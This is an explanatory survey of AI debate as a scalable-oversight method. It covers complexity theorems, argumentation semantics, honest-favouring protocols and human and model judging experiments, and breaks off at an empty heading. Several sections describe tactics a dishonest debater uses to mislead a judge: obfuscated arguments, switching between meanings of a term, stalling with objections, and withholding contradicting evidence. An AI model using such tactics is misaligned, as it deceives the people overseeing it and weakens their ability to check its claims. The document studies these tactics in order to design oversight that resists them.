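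If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement x that wins against every possible reply y. She wins if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further statement adds a quantifier, alternating between ∃ and ∀. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

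The proof uses the fact that every PSPACE problem can be translated into a quantified Boolean formula, a statement about true-or-false variables with alternating quantifiers. A tiny example is

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y ≠ z).

Alice wants the formula to come out true and chooses x and z. Bob wants it to come out false and chooses y. Alice sets x to true, Bob picks either value for y, and Alice sets z to the opposite value. She can always win this way, so the formula is true. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could copy her value and win, so the formula with the quantifiers in that order is false. Under best play, Alice wins if the formula is true and Bob wins if it is false. The judge only has to substitute the three chosen values and check the result. With n variables there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible combinations of values, but the judge checks only one.

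These debates can decide only problems in PSPACE, because an algorithm can apply backward induction to the tree of possible debates one branch at a time, reusing its memory.

Irving and colleagues give a more natural example, counting the primes from 1 to 16. The answer is six, but Alice says seven, with four in the first half and three in the second. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to the second. Alice now has to divide her three primes between 9–12 and 13–16, and says two and one. Bob points to 9–12. She says one is in 9–10 and one in 11–12, and Bob points to 9–10. Asked which of the two is prime, she picks 9. The judge checks that single number and finds that it is 3 × 3. Sixteen numbers take four halvings, and a range of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers takes n. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

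Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because they don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge that always applies H correctly. Later protocols address debaters with limited computing power.

### Graphs too large to write down

Caminada and Dunne (2019) note in *Strong admissibility revisited* that deciding grounded acceptance on a written-out graph takes polynomial time. Bowers and colleagues' algorithm for remoteness takes time proportional to the number of arguments and attacks. If winning a debate and having an accepted argument coincide, it may seem odd that acceptance is so easy to compute while winning a debate can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

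The difference lies in the size of the graph. A construction that comes from neither literature shows how the results fit together. In it, every possible transcript of a debate of fixed length, finished or unfinished, is an argument belonging to whoever spoke last. Each transcript attacks the transcript it extends by one statement. If the judge would rule against the last speaker of a finished transcript, that ruling is also an argument, which attacks the transcript and has no attackers.

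This graph has no cycles, because transcripts only get longer. A finished transcript is accepted exactly when the judge favours its last speaker. By backward induction, an unfinished transcript is accepted exactly when the other side has no winning continuation. So acceptance on this graph is the same as victory under best play.

However, the graph is too large to write down. A debate of 100 statements, each a simple yes or no, has about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible transcripts, so an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the graph's size could not finish in practice. The debaters make only 100 statements, but the judge has to trust that they chose the right ones.

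Even a small graph can have a very large dispute tree, because an argument appears once for every path that leads to it. Caminada and Dunne describe a family of graphs in which the number of branches in the proponent's winning strategy doubles with every four extra arguments, from 4 branches with 8 arguments to 2,048 with 44.

Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* avoids this growth with a game in which the opponent can go back and raise another objection. The proponent claims that an argument has to be accepted, and the opponent names attackers that might not be defeated. The opponent must concede an argument once all its attackers have been retracted, and must retract an attacker after conceding an argument that defeats it. In this game, the 44-argument case takes 88 moves.

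In this game, one victory by the proponent proves that the argument is accepted, even if the opponent played badly, because the opponent can concede an argument only after all its attackers have been retracted. A win in a debate that follows a single line of argument doesn't prove this. Covering every objection in the enormous graph of a PSPACE problem could take far too long, so Irving and colleagues rely on strong debaters instead.

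### Why the last speaker wins a bare chain

To apply grounded semantics to a finished transcript, a judge first has to turn it into a graph. The obvious way is to treat each statement as an attack on the one before it. The last statement then has no attacker and is accepted, so the one before it is rejected, the one before that is accepted, and so on. This method accepts everything the last speaker said and rejects everything the other debater said, whatever the debate was about.

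In the argument game, the player who speaks last rightly wins, because a dispute ends only when the other player has no reply. In a debate with a fixed number of turns, the other side may have a good reply but no turn left to make it. And if every statement automatically counted as a successful attack, the last speaker could win just by saying that the other side was wrong.

So the judge must also decide whether each attack is sound. Suppose a debate has six statements, with Alice making the odd-numbered ones and Bob the even-numbered ones. If all five attacks succeed, Alice's opening claim is rejected. But if statement 4 fails to undermine statement 3, then statement 3 stands and defeats statement 2, so Alice's opening claim is accepted, however good statements 5 and 6 are. If statement 5 were the first failed attack instead, statement 4 would stand and her claim would be rejected. In a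 chain like this, the debater who makes the first failed attack loses, and if no attack fails, the last speaker wins.

One mistaken judgement about an attack can reverse the verdict of a judge who otherwise applies the semantics perfectly. In some formal systems, an attack can fail because its target is stronger. The system behind *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments in ordinary language, compares strength when one argument contradicts part of another, but an objection to a reasoning step in the other argument always succeeds.

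The PSPACE theorem avoids the last-speaker problem because the judge, H, evaluates the whole transcript. In the example with x, y and z, Alice speaks last but still loses if she sets z equal to y. The theorem assumes that the final check is easy and that the judge gets it right, but that check may be the hardest part when people argue in ordinary language.

### Mistakes, cycles and turn limits

Even if the judge assesses every attack correctly, the transcript may lack the decisive argument, just as the ferry debate lacked the shipyard receipt. In the station puzzle without E, the careless opponent leaves out B, so grounded semantics accepts A on the transcript A–C–D. Bowers and colleagues point out that, in games generally, one play doesn't settle who would win from a position if both sides played their best.

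Cycles cause a different problem. A judge has to name a winner even when two rival answers attack each other and the game is a draw. In the argument game, a draw counts against the proponent, but a debate between two rival answers has no proponent. A turn limit can also hide the draw. If Alice and Bob keep repeating their cases until time runs out, and the judge treats each repetition as a new statement, the cycle becomes a chain and the last speaker wins.

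A ban on repetition would help, but it is hard to enforce. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) observe that software can block text repeated verbatim, but a judge has to notice when a debater rephrases an old point.

A turn limit can also change the result even when the graph has no cycle. In the station puzzle, A's defender needs two statements after the opening. If the debate ends after only one of them, the opponent's accusation goes unanswered and A loses, even though it is accepted on the full graph.

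### When does best play favour the truth?

Kovařík and Carey ask whether optimal debaters lead the judge to the truth, rather than whether their arguments are accepted. In their simplest model, called feature debate, the world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function of these features, also between 0 and 1. A debate runs as follows:

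1. Both debaters see the whole world and choose their answers at the same time.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each, until each has revealed N.
3. The judge, who knows how probable every possible world is, works out the expected value of the function given what they revealed.
4. Each debater loses points for the distance between its own answer and the judge's final belief, and gains points for the other's distance.

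Kovařík and Carey rule out lies about features because they assume that the opponent would point out a lie and that the judge could test the feature and penalise the liar.

They prove that optimal play always gives the true answer if the function depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. A single extra feature can ruin this. Suppose the answer is 1 if N + 1 particular features all equal 1, and 0 otherwise, and suppose they do all equal 1. The honest debater can reveal only N of them, and the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant ones. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that the last feature is exactly 1 is zero. The judge therefore believes the answer is 0 when it is 1, which is the largest possible error. (With yes-or-no features at even odds, the judge would end at one half instead.)

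Another of their examples shows how a dishonest debater can stall. They add pairs of features to a question, each consisting of an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. When the dishonest debater reveals a problem, the honest one has to use a turn to reveal its fix. In a stronger version, a single problem takes several turns to explain away. On the full argument graph every objection has an answer, so the honest claim would be accepted, but the debate can end before the honest debater has given all the answers.

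The model can also let the last speaker win whether or not it is right. For example, one question is whether an odd number of features have the value 1. Suppose there are ten features, all with the value 1, but the judge initially gives each only a 1% chance of having that value. Before the debate, the judge gives "odd" a probability of about 9%. This rises to 92% after a debater reveals one feature, then falls to 7% after a second is revealed. If each debater gets four turns, the last speaker always has a feature left to reveal. It can reverse the judge's belief by revealing that feature, or leave the belief roughly unchanged by revealing something irrelevant.

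Kovařík and Carey suggest testing whether a debate favours the truth by reversing the order of speakers. If the debaters' scores change a lot, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. Experimenters can run the same test with real judges.

Order stops mattering when every revealed fact is independent evidence about a yes-or-no question, so that its weight doesn't depend on the other facts. If belief is measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no"), each fact then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Both debaters present their strongest facts first, and there is only one optimal answer.

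That answer can still be wrong if one side has more evidence left over than the other. Suppose the judge starts undecided, Alice has three facts that each add 2 to the log-odds of her side, and Bob has twenty that each subtract 1. If each debater may present three facts, the judge ends with log-odds of 6 − 3 = 3, or about 95% confidence in Alice's side. With all the evidence, the log-odds would be 6 − 20 = −14, which makes Bob's side almost certain.

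Kovařík and Carey considered Dung's frameworks less relevant to their purpose, partly because the frameworks take the structure of the arguments as given. Kovařík and Carey wanted to connect arguments to the world they describe. Grounded semantics, applied to a feature debate, would accept every statement, because all of them are true and none attacks another. It would therefore accept both Alice's three facts and Bob's three facts. The judge has reason to accept all six, but ends up 95% confident in the wrong answer.

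## Which debate rules provably favour the honest side?

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. Real debaters can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. Experiments with people revealed this problem, and much of the later theory is an attempt to find rules under which the honest debater still wins.

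### The argument nobody can refute

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued about it before a judge who did not. One puzzle asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates fell short even with capable judges who took about an hour, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak points.

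The team therefore made the debates recursive. Each debater split its case into a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round covered only one disputed claim. This continued until the judge had a narrow question to decide, as in the prime-counting game.

Recursion made ambiguity a bigger problem. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase guarantees an overflow only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack.

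The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, which has no information about which step has since come under attack. If the copy keeps to one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge. With language models, making a copy only requires deleting the later messages from the input. In theory, when the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions have exponentially long proofs.

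Cross-examination does not help when neither debater knows where the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument is. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument of this kind. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Fast tests show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but choosing the right one every time, as the debate moves to smaller ranges, would amount to factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses wrong, the debate moves to a true claim and the dishonest debater wins.

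Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. They worried more about the physics debates, where the following recipe worked on every question they were studying:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.
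3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Repeat with the sub-claim.

After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true or the argument contains enough plausible false premises to support almost anything.

A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The debaters also disagreed very little about the individual claims at the bottom, at most by about 100% against 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. In both honest and obfuscated debates, one side says the argument is probably sound, the other says it has a mistake somewhere, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

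Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would have exposed an error. Random checks can do this if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only when it contains many errors.

### Writing out every step

The first provable remedy keeps the argument small enough for the honest debater to check in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The debaters can consult it too, because a capable model can predict a person's answers. Only the judge's questions go to people and take up their time.

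Suppose that working out an answer takes T steps, some of which require human judgement. The protocol is short:

1. Alice writes out all T steps.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, or accepts the answer.
3. The judge checks that step alone, and consults a person if it requires human judgement. Bob wins if the step is wrong.

Bob can check every step with roughly the effort it takes to solve the problem, so Alice cannot hide a flaw. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. "Doubly-efficient" means that the protocol saves work for both the honest debater and the judge.

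People disagree, so the main theorem allows the oracle to answer "yes" with some probability. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice reviews the published studies and leaves one out as flawed. She says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it, and Bob disputes this. The judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

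Small errors in such estimates could add up over many steps and change the answer. The theorem therefore assumes that if each judgement's probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × ε, for some fixed K. The judge then needs a number of human judgements proportional to K². The judge accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 and an incorrect one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

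The number of samples is constant but can still be large. With K = 1, the protocol as published draws about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. The theorem is about how the number of samples scales, and its constants are far too large to use in practice.

The more serious limitation is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible. A model may have learned shortcuts in training that let it solve a problem quickly, while an argument that a person could follow might be as long as the entire training data.

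Expanding only the disputed shortcut saves no work overall if one shortcut is wrong and neither debater knows which. If Alice uses 1,000 shortcuts and each expands into 1,000 checkable steps, she would write 2,000 steps instead of about a million. But Bob would have to expand all 1,000 shortcuts to find the wrong one, so Alice could obfuscate again.

### Putting odds on the sub-claims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each sub-claim is:

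1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks her claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, including the probability of each combination of them being true.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
5. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and after d levels a person judges what remains.

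At each level, Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction. Bob's score is the opposite of hers. The points at stake grow from level to level, so if Bob keeps lying until late in the debate, Alice gains more when he is caught than she lost before.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of which must be correct. Exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step has a 99% chance of being correct. These claims are consistent because he expects exactly one step to be wrong and considers each equally likely to be the false one. Alice can gain only by finding a step where 99% is badly wrong, but she can't identify the false step, and Bob is off by just one percentage point on each of the others.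 If she could find the false step, Bob could too with a little more computing power, and he would change his probabilities.

Now suppose that all 100 steps are correct and Bob is the dishonest one. He can state the same probabilities and again be off by only one percentage point on any step, so Alice gains almost nothing although she is right. The protocol distinguishes these two cases no better than Barnes and Christiano could, and it decides against Alice in both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

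An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that is less sensitive to errors. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. If a conclusion is decided by a majority of studies and two thirds of all the studies support it, ρ is only 4.

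The theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable decomposition, she can secure an expected score of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> against any Bob.
- Soundness: for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with only moderately more computing power holds her average score to at most the share of questions she answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, plus a small error.

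Soundness doesn't require stability, so an obfuscated argument gains Alice nothing on average. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors on the corrected July 2026 version.

The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of sub-claims, because he has to represent every combination of true and false sub-claims. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee is therefore useful only when Alice divides each claim into a few parts, and not when she treats a hundred studies as a hundred sub-claims.

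The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that the honest side is favoured on any particular one. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses the best reply. Bob can do well against any dishonest strategy Alice commits to, but he may need a different reply for each.

### Refusing fragile arguments

The three researchers who corrected the theorem then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let Bob object that an argument is too fragile:

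1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand combines these answers, and the result must match her claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity exceeds a set limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on it.
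4. After d levels a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it matches the person's.

In their example, Alice is an AI agent that has carried out a social-science project and claims that a modelling assumption is justified. The agreed rule is that the claim holds if a majority of the published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, so his chance of hitting a wrongly counted one is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. He doesn't need to know which papers are bad, and after a few picks he has probably caught her.

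If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper among the 50 would overturn it. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

Sensitivity, written ρ, is measured by fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight for which this is possible. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, 17 of those would have to be bad to reverse the majority, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says 50 of 99, one bad paper would reverse the majority, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

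Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would reverse it. Those answers have a combined weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. He has to succeed at every level, so his overall chance of exposing a false answer is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. Exposing one with near certainty takes on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> debates, multiplied by a logarithmic factor that depends on the desired certainty.

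The cost rises steeply with sensitivity. For a debate with three levels and 99 sub-claims at each step, which has 970,299 possible final claims, the worst cases are:

| What each step claims | ρ | Minimum chance of exposing a false answer in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority holds, and 66 of 99 support it | about 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| A majority holds, and 50 of 99 support it | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
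| All 99 must hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

Even in the first row, a dishonest Alice could win 63 debates out of 64, so a single win is weak evidence that she is right. A single loss is much stronger evidence against her, because an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses as long as the oracle's answers are correct. Mathematical proofs resemble the last row, since one false step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that debaters could give mathematical sub-claims to a computer proof checker and debate only the rest.

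The new protocol accepts the same class of stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. It works on each question, not just on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to train for, since a debater learning one doesn't have to keep adjusting to its opponent.

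They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ and all the final claims are different. Whichever final claims Bob and the judge are likely to check, some set of errors would reverse the conclusion and probably go unnoticed. To be right with probability 1 − ε, they need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup> judgements between them. With ρ = 4, three levels and 90% reliability, they need at least 52. The count includes judgements Bob predicts for himself, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks for very few but Bob has to check everything.

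Bob has little left to do in this protocol. He has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know its subject or produce a counterargument. He is more like an auditor picking receipts at random than a debater. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could get past the limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### Agreed rules and accepted arguments

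In 2018, Irving and colleagues noted that narrowing a debate to a single consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but they were unsure about other cases. Fractional block sensitivity gives an exact answer to this question for any rule that turns yes-or-no sub-claims into a yes-or-no conclusion.

Such a rule resembles an acceptance condition in formal argumentation. In Dung's graphs, if there are no cycles, every argument has the same condition, which is that none of its attackers is accepted. Abstract dialectical frameworks generalise this by giving each statement its own condition, which can be any rule that determines the statement's status from the statuses of those linked to it. For example, a claim could be accepted if at least 50 of these 99 papers are accepted, or if all of them are.

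A debate of the kind Li and colleagues describe can be read as a tree with such conditions, in which human judgements settle the statements at the bottom. Someone who knew all those judgements could work up the tree to find out whether the main claim is accepted. A claim with 50 supporting papers would be accepted just as one with 66 would, but under the debate rules Alice can defend only the one with 66. If exactly 50 of 99 papers are sound and support her, her claim is accepted under the agreed rule and correct by the human judgements, but she still loses unless she can find a less fragile argument for it.

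### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They again assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. Their main theorem is that this number grows only logarithmically with input length for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some extra information for each input length.

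After Alice and Bob debate, Alice writes out every elementary step by which the judge would reach a verdict. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three more bits, which give the step's result and its two inputs. If the judge's procedure has m steps, the judge reads log<sub>2</sub> m + 3 bits in total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that about 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. Twenty is also the minimum for any problem in which every input bit matters, since log<sub>2</sub> of a million is about 20. If the judge's procedure took 10<sup>18</sup> steps, their upper bound would be about 63. Both numbers are small, but in each query the judge reads one bit of the transcript rather than assessing whether an argument is sound. Alice also has to know the judge's procedure well enough to write out its steps.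 She can do this for an algorithm but not for a person, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave opaque judges such as language models as an open problem.

The other three protocols avoid this difficulty by treating human judgement as an oracle, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the oracle's answers then define what is correct. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of claim, the theorems guarantee the conclusion that follows from those misjudgements. The paper instead models a human checker who can make mistakes, and finds that each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

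Even random mistakes by judges can make a defeat much weaker evidence of dishonesty. Suppose people misjudge 5% of the final claims in the block-sensitivity debate, which has a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a false answer. An honest Alice loses 5% of her debates. A dishonest Alice reaches a false final claim in one debate out of 64 and loses 95% of those, plus 5% of the rest, for a total of about 6.4%. Telling the two apart therefore takes far more debates than the theorem suggests. The doubly-efficient protocol tolerates disagreement among people, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

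### Can debaters learn the honest strategy?

A proof that a good strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly adjusting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has for hard questions, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the procedure cannot be run. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of moderate size exists.

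Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small language models in prover-estimator debate, first with 1 billion parameters and later with 3 and 8 billion. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and larger commercial models stood in for the human oracle. Bob, the estimator, learned to match his probabilities to the oracle's labels for the sub-claims. Alice, the prover, used reinforcement learning to learn to find sub-claims on which Bob was wrong.

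Neither Alice nor Bob improved steadily. In the main experiment, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her behaviour barely differed from the untrained model's. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

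Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't automatically become something a model can learn, and they call the failure structural, not a matter of scale. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because they used small models, shallow debates and noisy oracle labels, and didn't test obfuscated arguments. Training also departed from the theory, in which Bob's reward is the opposite of Alice's and nobody labels all his sub-claims. Since Alice barely changed, the experiment shows that learning failed to start, but it doesn't show where the game would lead if learning did start. Guan and Hou themselves say the results don't refute the protocol.

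*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies the learning problem mathematically. In its model, questions arrive one at a time. For each question, a proposer predicts the answer, the two sides argue, and the judge says which answer the transcript supports. The debaters don't know the judge's standards in advance and never see the true answer, so they have to infer from the verdicts alone what the judge counts as a good argument.

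Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters cannot learn if each only tries to win, but can learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate. A cooperative opponent still raises objections, but chooses them to help the judge reach the right answer.

They also prove that learning from debate can be very sensitive to the judge's errors. For any fixed number D greater than 1, debaters can learn some problems with D mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to D × k. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label after each prediction, and if k of those labels are wrong, the best methods make about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. If D is 10 and 100 verdicts or labels are wrong, the ordinary learner's mistakes stay close to 100 in the long run, while the debaters' can be on the order of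 1,000.

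## When does debate help a judge find the correct answer?

The theorems concern debaters who play perfectly or nearly perfectly, but most experiments have used untrained debaters. Researchers prompt existing models, or hire people, to argue for an answer, then count how often the judge picks the answer the researchers know is correct. The results vary widely. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points in one study and lowered it by 25 points for one of the judges in another. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the judge could see and what the researchers compared debate with.

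### Debates about a hidden text

Two early experiments found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right or wrong answers to questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories. The writers backed each argument with up to three excerpts. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All could look at the passage, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw both the excerpts and the arguments. Seeing the excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. On the largest group of questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments.

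The writers had not seen the opposing case, so they had not rebutted it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each decision. With arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% of the time and otherwise abstained. With only the story and the excerpts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, which was not a significant difference.

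In both experiments, the comparison group already had the excerpts the writers had chosen. The experiments therefore measured what arguments add to evidence the judge can already see. Later researchers hid the story, so they measured the combined effect of evidence and argument.

In experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they had not read. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. When GPT-4 argued, they were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, which is not a significant difference. One reason is that GPT-4 was less convincing than people when it defended a wrong answer, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose the error. Judges chose correctly 87% of the time against dishonest GPT-4 consultants, compared with 60% against dishonest human consultants. GPT-4 also used quotations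 poorly in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

Khan and colleagues found that debates between models greatly improved judges' accuracy on questions from the same collection. The debating model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 48% of the time with no help, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%. Selecting more persuasive arguments made the model judge more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies.

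Hiding the text matters because a judge who has not read the story starts with close to a 50% chance of choosing correctly, and every genuine quotation is new information. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that contradicts their answer, but an opponent in a debate has a reason to quote it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In the ferry debate, Bob would help the judge a great deal by producing the shipyard receipt. A judge who had already read the whole archive would need Bob only if they had overlooked or misunderstood the receipt.

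Khan and colleagues also gave the GPT-4-Turbo judge the full text, and its accuracy rose to 92.5%. Debate therefore recovered about 60% of the accuracy the judge lost without the text. That is useful if the evidence is too long for anyone to read, but it does not show that debate helps judges reason about evidence they already have. The gain also depends on software that checks the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

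Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, so not every error came from missing evidence. This amounts to only about nine debates, because the judges made few errors overall.

### Debates with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge sees everything the debaters see. They used nine sets of two-choice questions. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

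With hidden articles, debate beat both consultancy and direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article worked better still, even for weak judges. When nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but on the text-only questions its advantage over direct answering depended on the judge:

- GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
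- Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate than when they answered directly.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from debaters no more capable than itself. They also suspect that developers train models mainly to answer questions, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. Asking judges to reason step by step before ruling either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues guess that the weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

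The results are more favourable to debate when the stronger model chooses which answer to defend. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. In open consultancy, judges mostly went along with its choice whether or not it was right. In open debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Because the model was usually right, overall accuracy was no higher than in open consultancy. For training, catching more wrong choices may still be worth rejecting more right ones.

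### Two conditions on the critic and the judge

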